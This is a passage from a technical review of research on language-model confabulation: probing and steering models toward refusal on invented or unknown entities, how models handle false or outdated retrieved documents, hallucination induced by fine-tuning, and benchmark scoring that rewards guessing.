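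They also searched for features that separate right answers from wrong ones, leaving out questions the model refused to answer. The best feature in Gemma 2B's chat version also responds to ordinary text about things that are undisclosed or under investigation. Its activation before the model answered separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.732. This is well above chance, but a filter based on it would still let through many false answers and withhold many true ones.

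### Invented diseases, proteins and airports

Ardoin and colleagues studied entities that don't exist. They wrote 1,510 questions in eight categories: English words, French words, proteins, celebrities, airports, medicine, law and culture. Each category mixes real names with invented ones. The team made up the invented names with help from chatbots and searched the web to check that these names had no major results.

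They recorded activations from the chat version of Llama-3-8B at layer 14 of 32, at the last token before the answer. They compressed these with sparse principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns of variation that each involve only some of an activation's 4,096 numbers. To build a steering vector, they averaged the compressed activations separately for real and invented names, took the difference between the two averages, and converted it back to full size. The resulting vector changes fewer of the activation's numbers than an ordinary difference in means would.

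A classifier trained on celebrities separated real from invented names in the other categories with 91.5% to 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on the medical questions did no better than chance on most other categories, even though classifiers trained on the other seven categories sorted the medical questions with 92.5% accuracy. The compression doesn't use the labels, so it may have picked up a difference between the medical questions other than whether the names were real.

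As a control, the team kept the celebrities' names but asked for the last letter of each name, or whether it rhymed with "Morning". Classifiers trained on these prompts scored about 50% on the other categories, compared with 90% to 94% for those trained on questions about the person. The direction therefore seems to depend on whether the model needs knowledge about the name, not just on whether the string is strange. When the task was to write the name backwards, accuracy was 71%, so the separation isn't complete.

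To measure the effect of steering with the celebrity vector, the team had a language model judge whether each answer contained invented information, and its judgments matched human labels 95% of the time. At moderate strengths, steering reduced confabulation and left answers about real names largely unaffected. At extreme strengths, the model also "forgot" real entities. The rates are published only as curves on a graph, so the size of the reduction is approximate.

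Strong steering also made some answers incoherent. For the same reduction in confabulation, the sparse vector caused less incoherence than a plain difference-in-means vector. Steering had fewer side effects on real names in Qwen2.5-14B than in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

The results for real names are weak evidence of whether the answers were true, because the judge is instructed to check whether a text contains information on the topic, not whether the information is correct. Llama's unsteered output included the claim that Hangzhou's airport serves over 1.5 million passengers daily, which would be nearly 550 million a year, about five times the traffic of the world's busiest airport. This evaluation would count that answer as successful retrieval. The airport is real and the model recognises it, but the figure is a fabrication of the kind that Anthropic's account would predict.

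### Detecting an invented name without controlling the answer

The vectors in these experiments came from signals that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and adding them changed the answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) argue that signals that distinguish the two often do not change the answers when added. They worked mainly with Gemma 2-2B-it, the chat version of the smaller model that Ferrando and colleagues used.

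The team first studied a behaviour that one direction could both detect and change. When asked for JSON, a data format, the model always wrapped its output in the marks that set off a block of code. The team computed the direction by subtracting the output weights for the code marks from those for an opening curly bracket. This direction separated wrapped from clean output, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the marks from every answer, which none of 100 random directions did.

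They then compared questions about real entities with questions about invented ones, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" On questions held out from its training, a probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onward (AUC 1.000), so it wasn't just fitting arbitrary labels. A single attention head also separated them perfectly. Yet the model made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented entities.

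The team built two detection directions. The first is the average activation for invented entities minus the average for real ones. The second comes from the output weights, which include a separate row for scoring each token. The team averaged the rows for cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and subtracted the average for confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). They built a refusal direction in the same way, using "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" minus "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

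The word-based detection direction and the direction built from activations were both nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with cosines of 0.12 and −0.06 respectively.

Adding the word-based detection direction cut fabrication from about 70% to 40% on 100 invented entities and caused no refusals on 50 real ones. The direction built from activations separated invented from real entities just as well, but adding it made the model fabricate more. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder feature for unrecognised names by up to 50 times had no effect on refusals and reduced the number of correct answers by two. Switching off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two groups changed nothing. Similarly, the probe in Minerva detected a false premise but did not control the model's answers.

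### Why the detector might backfire

Galeone and colleagues trace the failure to the end of the network. At layer 25, the model's most likely next token for the Norlandia question is "Nor", with a probability of about 99%. The part of the activation unrelated to detection, which includes what leads the model to repeat the name, is typically about 12 times as large as the part along the word-based detection direction. Removing the smaller part does not change the prediction.

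This explains why the direction has little influence on the first token, but not why the model fabricates. "Norlandia is a fictional country" also begins with "Nor", so the model could repeat the name and still decline to invent a capital. The team found that the same imbalance was even stronger for real entities.

The late layers may be the more important part of the explanation. An average taken near the output reflects the words the model is about to write, which for invented entities often include the name itself. Adding this average could therefore encourage the model to start the kind of answer it already gives, instead of signalling to it that the name is unfamiliar.

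Ferrando and colleagues obtained nearly 100% refusal in the same small Gemma model with a feature that also came from activations. Their best features were in the middle layers, and they steered at the name and the tokens after the question. The feature that failed for Galeone and colleagues was in layer 22, by which point the model has probably finished much of the retrieval. Ardoin and colleagues reduced confabulation by steering a middle layer of a different model. So it seems too broad to conclude that activation-based detectors can't control fabrication. Adding Galeone and colleagues' direction at each layer in turn, with the strength scaled to the activation, would test whether the layer explains the difference.

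The word-based direction is also an odd example of a detector. The team chose its words because they open cautious or confident answers, so adding it directly raises the score of "Unfortunately" and lowers that of "Paris". One would therefore expect it to give some control over caution even if it had nothing to do with recognising names.

### The 15° rotation

To improve on the word-based detector, the team turned it partly toward refusal. They first removed from the refusal direction whatever it shared with the detection direction, then combined the two:

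d = cos θ · (detection) + sin θ · (the rest of refusal)

The result is the detection direction alone at θ = 0° and the refusal part alone at 90°. At 15°, the detection direction has a weight of 0.97 and the refusal part has a weight of 0.26, so the result is still mostly the detection direction.

The team chose 15° after trying six angles on 20 invented and 20 real entities. They then tested it on 115 other questions. Of these, 30 were about obviously invented names, such as Karvistan, 30 were about invented names meant to sound plausible, such as the Treaty of Valmora, and 55 were about real things.

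| Type of question | Number | Without steering | With the 15° direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious inventions | 30 | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Plausible inventions | 30 | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Easy real questions | 25 | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real questions | 20 | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| Real names that sound invented | 10 | 60% correct | 60% correct |

The model wrongly refused one of the 55 real questions, a false-positive rate of 1.8%. With so few questions, the true rate could be close to 10%. When steered at two thirds of this strength, the model wrongly refused none of the real questions, but it refused only 33% of the plausible inventions.

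The gain in refusals is large, but it's unclear how much of it comes from the rotation, because the larger test compares the rotated direction only with no steering, not with the original detector. In the small trial, the model refused 12 out of 20 times without steering, 17 with the original detector, 18 with the 15° rotation and 16 with the 90° rotation. A difference of one answer isn't enough to show that 15° is better than 0°, and the team calls this trial underpowered. Running all three directions on the 115 questions would show whether the rotation helps.

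Even without steering, the refusal rate depended heavily on the choice of invented names, ranging from 13% for the plausible ones to 60% in the small trial. A refusal rate from one set of names is therefore a poor guide to how a steered model will do on another.

### An angle that does not predict steerability

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the detection and refusal directions does not predict whether steering will work. For the code marks, the two directions had seemed perfectly aligned only because the team used a single vector for both purposes. When they built a separate detector from activations, its cosine with the controlling direction was near zero, as it was for fabrication. Steering worked well in one case and poorly in the other, so the angle can't explain the difference.

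The angle between detection and refusal depends on which detector the researcher builds, because very different directions can separate real entities from invented ones. For example, if each activation had two numbers, with real entities clustered tightly around (0, 0) and invented ones around (5, 5), either number alone would separate the groups perfectly, yet the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles. In 2,304 dimensions, there are many more such directions. Galeone and colleagues' two detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

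They suggest checking instead whether the controlling direction also works as a detector. For the code marks it did, with an AUC close to 1, but the refusal direction separated invented from real entities with an AUC of only about 0.7. The idea is reasonable, but it only describes these two behaviours and has not been tested as a rule.

The team still treats the angle as a stable property of language models, because the word-based cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. It was also almost identical before and after instruction training in Gemma 2-2B (0.1197 and 0.1200). But the word lists themselves could produce much of this agreement. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If every word's row had the same length and no two rows overlapped, these shared words alone would give a cosine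 of

(1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

Real rows overlap, so the match with 0.12 is only rough evidence of the cause. Still, the team used the same lists for every model, so one would expect a similar small positive number even if the models had little else in common. Repeating the measurement with lists that share no words would show how much of the cosine remains.

The models' behaviour varied far more than their angles. Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity, Qwen-2.5-1.5B refused 40%, and Gemma 2-2B-it usually answered. In small tests with 15 invented and 15 real entities per model, steering raised Qwen's refusals to 93%, and steering in the opposite direction made Llama fabricate answers 80% of the time. Neither change made the answers about real entities worse. Gemma 2-9B had almost the same angle as Gemma 2-2B-it but was hard to steer.

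### Invented names and ordinary ignorance

Questions about invented entities are convenient tests because nobody has to establish what the model knows. They have no true answer, so abstaining is always right and any specific answer is a confabulation. But people mostly ask about real things, and the signals that reveal an invented name such as "Karvistan" may not reveal an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge.

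Part of the difficulty is that invented names look unusual. Each token enters the model as a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. In Galeone and colleagues' experiment, the norm of the name's embedding (its length as a vector) separated real from invented entities with 83% accuracy before the first layer ran. The model can't have tried to recall a fact by then, so the norm probably reflects how rare the name's pieces are. A probe at layer 5 could use the same information.

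The team replies that one attention head also separates obscure real entities from common ones, with an AUC of 0.993. But obscure places usually have rare names too, so Nauru and France differ in more than how much the model knows about them. Ardoin and colleagues' last-letter control is better evidence against a purely visual cue, but it concerns a different model and a later stage of processing.

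Invented words can also suggest real ones. Llama defined "chorkle" as a combination of a chuckle and a gurgle, and gave "abdomen" as a synonym for the invented French word "périton", which resembles the French word for peritoneum. A person might reasonably make the same guesses about a misspelled word. Counting such guesses as confabulations mixes failing to admit ignorance with trying to work out what the user meant.

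In the rotation experiment, Gemma got only four real questions wrong without steering, all among the ten about names that sound invented. It answered all 45 easy and obscure real questions correctly, so those questions can show whether steering breaks known answers, but not whether it stops the model from making up answers it doesn't know. With steering, Gemma still got 60% of the ten right, and it refused only one real question, about Hieronymus Bosch's painting *The Garden of Earthly Delights*. If the team counted every refusal of a real question as a false positive, steering turned none of the four errors into a refusal.

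Four questions are too few to support a conclusion, but they are the cases that matter most to a user. Ferrando and colleagues' data would allow a better test, because their unknown entities are real and the labels are based on what the model could answer. Researchers could match known and unknown players whose names are equally rare, and add questions about players the model recognises but facts it lacks. If steering works only on unfamiliar names, it would not correct the errors on these added questions.

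## Real facts the model never learned

A model almost certainly hasn't learned about real events after its cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Researchers can check the true answers, but nobody had written them down when the developer collected the text, so steering should have no stored answer to restore.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked whether steering along a single direction can turn most confabulations into refusals when a model hasn't learned the fact. Kazei steered three small instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and only trained probes on a fourth, Qwen3-4B. Kazei calls any confident wrong answer a confabulation, including wrong answers about older facts that the model may have stored.

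### Separating the date from the knowledge

If a test contains only famous old facts and recent events, the model will get most of the old ones right and most of the recent ones wrong. A probe that only detects "2025" in the question can then seem to detect what the model knows. To separate knowledge from recency, Kazei added obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for best actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). These facts were probably in the training data, but a small model should often get them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered the 784 questions as follows.

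| Questions | Number | Correct | Refused | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen got two thirds of the obscure questions wrong and refused none of them. It refused only questions about recent events, and nearly all of those refusals began with words like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". It seems to refuse because a question sounds recent, not because it lacks the answer.

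*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) controls for a similar shortcut, in which a model declines every future-tense question and so could appear to recognise what nobody can know. The control includes future-tense questions with definite answers, such as whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now will ring before the hour, and present-tense questions that nobody can answer, such as what a covered die shows.

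A wrong answer to an obscure question doesn't prove that the model never learned the fact, either. Judging from Kazei's figures, Gemma answered 98 of the 153 questions correctly and Llama answered 115, so small models can learn many of these facts. Qwen may have stored some that it couldn't recall, and Kazei took only one answer to each question, with reasoning switched off. For example, one "obscure" question was who the 27th US president was, and Qwen named Theodore Roosevelt, the predecessor of the correct answer, William Howard Taft.

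Larger models also have gaps in their knowledge of events before their training cutoffs. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 100 such events. In some categories, including politics, Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong about nearly all the events they claimed to recall.

### What the question alone gives away

Kazei trained probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. Kazei also trained four classifiers without the activations, to measure how much the activations added. One used the words of the question, and another used simple features such as the question's length and any year it mentioned. The third added the subject area to those simple features, and the fourth also added the category (well known, obscure or after the cutoff). A probe is evidence about the model's internal state only to the extent that it outperforms the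 best of these four classifiers.

| What Qwen3-1.7B's classifiers predict | Always guessing the commoner label | Best classifier without activations | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after the cutoff | 62.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| Correct or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Correct or not, before the cutoff | 52.7% | 81.8% | 84.8% |
| Correct or not, obscure only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |
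| Refusal or false answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Refusal or false answer, after the cutoff | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% |

A probe on Qwen's activations before it answers predicted whether the answer would be right with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 80.0% from the question and its category alone. On the obscure questions, the probe did worse than a classifier that didn't use activations. So on this test, we see little sign that the activations add information about whether the answer will be right.

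The probe predicted refusals better, by 7.4 points overall and by 9.6 points on the recent questions alone, where the presence of a recent date can't explain the lead. The lead was 16.3 points for Gemma but only 2.2 for Llama, which is within the variation between test splits.

Even this lead may be weak evidence about whether Qwen registers its own ignorance. In a sample of 30 refusals and 30 false answers, all the refusals began with one of a few stock openings, such as "As" or "There", but only three of the false answers did. The first word alone would therefore sort 57 of the 60 correctly, so the result can be predicted from the visible output, as in the experiments of Villuri and colleagues. Kazei accepts the modest reading that the probe detects a commitment to a refusal opening, not general self-knowledge.

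Llama's activations did contain more information about correctness on two other sets of questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. For Llama, the probe's lead was 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B, and most of the probe's lead on Llama remained when Kazei left out the refusals. Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model, but the probe's lead on it was only 5.8 points on PopQA, so size doesn't explain the difference. Kazei suggests that the difference comes from Meta training Llama 3 to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, but the two model families differ in many other ways.

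### Steering Qwen toward refusal

Kazei took the direction the probe used to separate refusals from false answers on recent questions and added it once, at the last token of the prompt, after the last of the model's 28 layers. The model then wrote its answer without further steering. The table gives the results as counts, calculated from the published percentages. Strength is the size of the change relative to the average length of the activation.

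| Strength | 30 false answers: refusal opening | 30 false answers: became refusals | 30 correct answers: still correct | 30 correct answers: became false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 4 | 26 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| 1.8 | 30 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

At a strength of 0.9, nearly all the false answers began like refusals, but only nine of the 30 ended as refusals. In most of the others, the model went on to give an answer. For example, Jacques Audiard directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, but Qwen named Luis Llosa without steering. With steering, it began "As of 2024" and named Miguel Ángel Martínez, which is also wrong.

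The same setting also lost 13 of the 30 correct answers, nine of which became false. In an equal sample of false answers, it turned the same number, nine, into refusals.

Random directions of the same size produced at most 12 refusal openings and four refusals among the 30 false answers, so the effect on the openings is clear. The difference between nine and four refusals could be chance, although refusal directions chosen in two other ways gave similar results. One came from a sparse-autoencoder feature and the other from directly optimising a vector to produce the opening words.

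All 30 false answers were to questions about recent events. Kazei also measured how answers opened on a mix of older and recent questions, but not how many of those answers ended as refusals. The obscure facts therefore help interpret the probes but don't show whether steering would make Qwen admit ignorance about older facts.

### Why the first word matters so much

Kazei changed the activation after the last layer, so the change could directly affect only the model's choice of first token. The model computes every later token from the text so far and from activations that the change didn't touch, so the change could affect the rest of the answer only through that first token.

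Kazei got much the same result without changing the activations. Forcing the answer to begin with "As" turned 11 of the same 30 false answers into refusals, and forcing it to begin with "No" produced eight refusals and two correct answers. Steering at this point is therefore an indirect way to choose the first word, and its modest success rate doesn't show what an earlier or sustained intervention could do.

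In Gemma, Kazei steered at layer 19 of 26, where the change can affect more than the first word. At most, steering turned 26 of 30 false answers into refusals, but the added vector was about six times as long as the activation. Steering the opposite way at the same strength produced 12 refusals, so the size of the disturbance accounts for some of the effect. At strengths of 0.3 and 0.9, steering produced 9 and 12 refusals, compared with 1 to 6 for random directions. The published results for Gemma don't include correct answers, so we don't know how many of those steering would also turn into refusals.

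Before steering, Llama refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it didn't answer correctly. The remaining 12 were too few for a useful test, and strong steering in either direction made Llama refuse most of them.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, steered the middle layers of Qwen3-4B. They built a direction for missing knowledge from 64 pairs of questions that differ only in a name, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. It steered abstention better than a direction built from unrelated sets of questions. Adding it at some layers made the model abstain more often on questions about invented names, but also on questions with real answers. The team didn't check whether the remaining answers were correct.

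### Refusals that are not admissions of ignorance

Kazei's success rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. When asked who was US Attorney General in February 2025, Qwen answered that there was none. Qwen3-1.7B, which also graded the answers, counted this false statement as a refusal. But when Qwen denied that Ridley Scott had made a sequel to *Gladiator*, the grader marked the answer wrong.

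Google's Gemini graded the unsteered answers with web search and classed 38 of the 147 refusals as false answers. A second grader agreed with the Qwen judge on 85% of 60 steered answers and did not tend to find fewer refusals. Even so, the published rates combine truthful replies of "I don't know" with less useful denials that a film or a public official exists.

Since a fixed vector can't supply a missing name, an honest refusal counts as success here. Steering Qwen away from refusal helps to check whether the names were missing. At the strongest setting, 25 of 30 refusals became answers, 23 of them false and two correct. One would expect mostly confabulated answers like these if Qwen had stored few of the names.

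### When a steered answer turns out to be right

Steering corrected at most three of Qwen's 30 false answers, whatever the refusal direction or strength. If it had corrected many answers about recent events, that would have suggested the model had seen the facts after all, or had guessed them.

Qwen may have learned some of the "post-cutoff" facts, because it answered 95 of the 488 questions correctly without steering, while Llama answered only one. In science, Qwen scored 42% on recent questions and 29% on older ones. Kazei attributes this gap to questions about companies such as OpenAI and SpaceX, whose answers Qwen had apparently learned in later training.

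According to the benchmark's records, 107 of the recent questions have answers that predate the stated cutoff of September 2024, 74 of them by more than a month. Qwen refused to answer one of these, which asked what album Taylor Swift released in April 2024, but the answer could have been in its training data. An automated check also flagged 22 questions as having wrong answers or false premises and 43 as ambiguous.

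A fact can also become predictable before the event. Studios announce casts and titles long before a film opens, and "Gladiator II" is an easy guess for the name of a sequel to *Gladiator*. People who test forecasting systems face the same problem. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) checks very confident, correct predictions for signs of leaked information, such as a model using the past tense for an event after its cutoff.

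Kazei's experiment shows that steering can correct answers by luck. Kazei tried to steer Qwen toward correct answers by changing its activations at layer 18 along the direction of the correctness probe. The strongest setting corrected five of 30 false answers, but steering equally hard in the opposite direction also corrected five. Across all settings, the corrections came from the same ten questions, and five of these accounted for most of them. They included famous facts that the model had narrowly missed and recent facts that it demonstrably knew. The vector had disturbed answers that were already close to changing, rather than supplying missing facts.

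### What larger models might change

Models that know equally much can differ in how often they refuse to answer, including models larger than Kazei's. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described 38.8% of the entities correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7% because Llama abstained more often. Equally knowledgeable larger models may therefore differ in how much steering can correct, depending on how their developers trained them.

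In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about real players, films, cities and songs. They built a direction for the difference between known and unknown entities, then copied its value from a question about an unknown entity into a matched question about a known one. Unlike a strong push, this uses only values that occur naturally in the model. It reproduced much of the difference in abstention between the two kinds of question, but copying the value from known to unknown had little effect. The direction can therefore trigger abstention in this model, although the model may not depend on it when it abstains without intervention.

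Che and Li found the opposite in Gemma 2 2B, where removing the signal had a stronger effect than adding it. They also tested the "unknown entity" feature that Ferrando and colleagues had used to make Gemma refuse. The feature barely changed abstention until they pushed it outside its natural range. Kazei's results fit this pattern. Judging from the published averages, Qwen's refusals and false answers naturally differ along the probe direction by about a quarter of the activation's length. Steering at a strength of 0.3, slightly more than that gap, produced only four refusals out of 30.

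We still lack a test that steers a larger model, starting in the middle layers, on recent events, obscure facts it fails to answer correctly, and facts it knows. The test would count true, false and withheld answers for each group. The benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) would suit this test because it separates events after the cutoff from obscure facts and invented entities, and adjusts the cutoff for each model.

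Invented events give researchers more control over what a model has seen. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) gives a model a fictional cutoff of December 2035 and asks about events that appear nowhere in its training material. About half the events fall before the cutoff and half after. The model should abstain on both halves, so a model that has only learned to abstain when dates are late will fail on the earlier half.

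## Supplying the missing fact, or declining to answer

A model that never learned where Brenda Johnston was born can name the right city only by luck or with outside help. A user or a search system can put the fact in the prompt, and a developer can put it in the weights through further training. If neither happens, the model's best answer is "I don't know".

### Putting the fact in the prompt

Retrieval systems search a collection of documents for text related to a question and add what they find to the prompt, so the model only has to read the answer. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, cites an older experiment with GPT-4. Adding search results to the prompt raised the model's accuracy by 47 percentage points on FreshQA, a test that includes questions about changing facts.

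Retrieval can still fail if the system finds the wrong document or the model misuses the right one. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) separates these failures with questions about documents whose provisions change over time. Models answered 33.9% of the items correctly from memory and another 37.0% when given the correct document. They got the remaining 29.2% wrong even with the correct provision in the prompt. In 17.3% of cases, models succeeded when given the document but failed when they relied on a search system to find it.

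Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods that brought in external knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, while the others corrected almost none. What the study counts as confabulations can include errors about facts stored in the weights. The 20% rate may be low partly because the added text isn't guaranteed to contain the missing fact.

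### When the document is wrong

A model that accepts a true answer from a document may accept a false one just as readily. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested this on 450 questions, mostly about creative works. Each came with a one-sentence "document" that gave a false answer, such as the wrong director for a film. In one condition, the model saw the sentence and the question together. In another, it saw the sentence after its own answer was already in the conversation.

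| Model | Correct with no document | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after giving its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% |

Knowing the answer did little to stop most of these models from following the false sentence. In a third condition, which reminded the model of its earlier answer within a single message, Claude followed the false sentence on 95% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 93% of those it had got right. Only Llama kept its right answers clearly more often than its wrong ones.

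The instruction given to the model matters more. On 100 questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Claude and GPT-5.5 each followed the document's false sentence five times, Gemini six, Llama 41 and DeepSeek 63. These counts come from the results for famous and obscure subjects. The paper's headline rates are higher because they leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's own knowledge. Those made up 34 of Claude's 100 answers and 49 of Gemini's, so a model that rejected the false document often didn't give the answer it remembered.

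A wrong document can therefore lead a model to answer incorrectly even when it can recall the correct facts. In an example from *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), a document describes the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Under each of two instructions, Claude recalled his comet discoveries and his work as a guitar teacher, but it partly accepted the false claim under one and rejected it under the other.

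A false document can also lead a model to invent further claims. When a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska, but no such village exists. An automated check flagged claims of independent knowledge in 15% of the answers in which Llama followed the document, though manual review suggests the true figure is nearer 9%.

A model can be right to follow the text, because someone who supplies a passage may want to know what it says. In the same follow-up, eight models followed an instruction to answer only from the document, giving its false answer 95% to 99% of the time. The test is also artificial, since a bare false sentence is not much like a page of search results.

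### Documents that used to be right

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) used a more realistic kind of wrong document. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which official guidance had reversed. One is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end *Chevron* deference, the doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. For each case, they built one document from a current source and one from an outdated one. They counted a failure only if the model answered correctly without a document and wrongly with the outdated document.

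When the models were not told to trust the document, outdated evidence overturned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's. Telling them to follow it raised these rates to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. Models followed the current documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so high compliance with good evidence is a poor indicator of whether a model can recognise bad evidence.

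Dates alone helped only modestly. In 50 cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document fixed and changed the supposed date of the model's answer, so that the same advice was valid in one prompt and obsolete in the other. The models often failed to switch answers. When the prompt also stated when the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47, and in all 50 when a small table gave the same information.

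Changing activations worked here too. The team copied the activations at the answering date from a prompt where the document was still valid into the matching prompt where it had expired. This moved Qwen's preference toward the old answer by 23.1 points of output score and Llama's by 7.8. Copying at the document's own date, which was identical in both prompts, moved the preference by less than 0.05. The model had both answers as options, so the intervention only had to change which one it chose. The team tested at most 20 cases per model, all of which already showed the expected switch.

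For a retrieval system, the practical remedy is to filter out expired documents before the model sees them. A ranking method that accounted for documents' dates and any signs that they had been replaced reduced these failures by 4.6 to 10.0 points, provided the dates were accurate.

### Putting the fact in the weights

Fine-tuning a model on new facts removes the need to supply a document with every question, but it can damage the model's existing knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that models fine-tuned on unfamiliar facts began to give false answers to questions they had previously answered correctly. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect and looked for its cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

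Researchers used several prompts to sort questions into those a model always answered correctly and those it never did. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions of each kind, with the right answers, and tested it on familiar questions that were not in the training set.

| Training | Unfamiliar facts learned | Other familiar facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar facts only | not included | 95.8% |
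| Both kinds, all weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Both kinds, MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Both kinds, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

Accuracy on the other familiar facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. Training on familiar facts alone caused no such fall, so the unfamiliar facts caused it rather than fine-tuning in general.

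Training only the attention layers prevented most of the loss but taught the model almost none of the new facts. This method is useful when a developer wants to change how a model responds but not what it knows. The result is also weak evidence that the unfamiliar facts were missing from the weights. If the model had stored many of them and just couldn't retrieve them, one might expect training the attention layers to recover more than 1%.

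To add facts with less damage, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation. They trained the model on familiar facts for one pass through the data, kept a frozen copy, and then trained on both kinds of fact with an extra penalty:

total loss = loss on the training answers + λ × distance from the frozen copy

The distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's, and λ, set to 1 here, controls how much weight it gets. The model came within 1.5 points of ordinary training on the new facts and lost only about two points on the other familiar facts. In ordinary instruction training, the method also reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

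The damage seems to come from overlap between new and old facts. When the team taught the model facts about invented places with city-like names (for example, that "Bergadena" is in Greece), the model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the invented places had random codes for names, even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting, so lack of storage space is a poor explanation.

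Training on codes also rewards the model for answering questions beyond its knowledge, so the codes are also evidence against the idea that this reward makes the model forget. But "hallucination" in this work means losing an answer the model used to give, and a model could keep all its old answers while becoming more likely to invent new ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier evidence of something closer to this, in which fine-tuned models responded to questions they couldn't answer by imitating the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in their training data.

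Nor does a fall in accuracy show that training erased the old facts, since some may only have become harder to recall.

Knowledge editing changes a single fact by making a small, calculated change to the weights instead of training on examples. In a simple version, the editor chooses a vector k that matches the subject's activation and a vector u that produces the new answer, and adds their product to a weight matrix W:

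(W + ukᵀ)h = Wh + (k·h)u

If k·h is 1 for the edited subject, that subject gets the full change. A related subject with a k·h of 0.3 gets 30% of it, whether or not the fact about that subject should change. Editing methods are designed to choose a k that barely overlaps with other subjects, but side effects can accumulate over many edits. The model may also fail to update facts that follow from the new one. For example, after an edit changes who runs a company, the model may still describe the previous chief executive's career when asked where the company's head used to work.

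### Why tests reward guessing

Adding facts can never cover every question, so a model also needs to decline to answer some. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that training and testing discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly.

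| Scoring | Guesses on the other 40 | Abstains on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost nothing | 60 + 4 = 64 | 60 |
| Wrong answers cost one point | 60 + 4 − 36 = 28 | 60 |

Under the usual scoring, the guessing model wins by four points while giving 36 false answers. If a guess has probability p of being right and a wrong answer loses c points, guessing scores p − c(1 − p) on average. This beats abstaining only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. The chance has to exceed 50% with a one-point penalty and 75% with a three-point penalty.

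In a talk with the same title, Vempala, a co-author of the paper, proposes such scoring, with a point for a right answer, zero for uncertainty and a negative score for an error. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring, because a separate hallucination test does little to change incentives if the best-known rankings still reward guessing.

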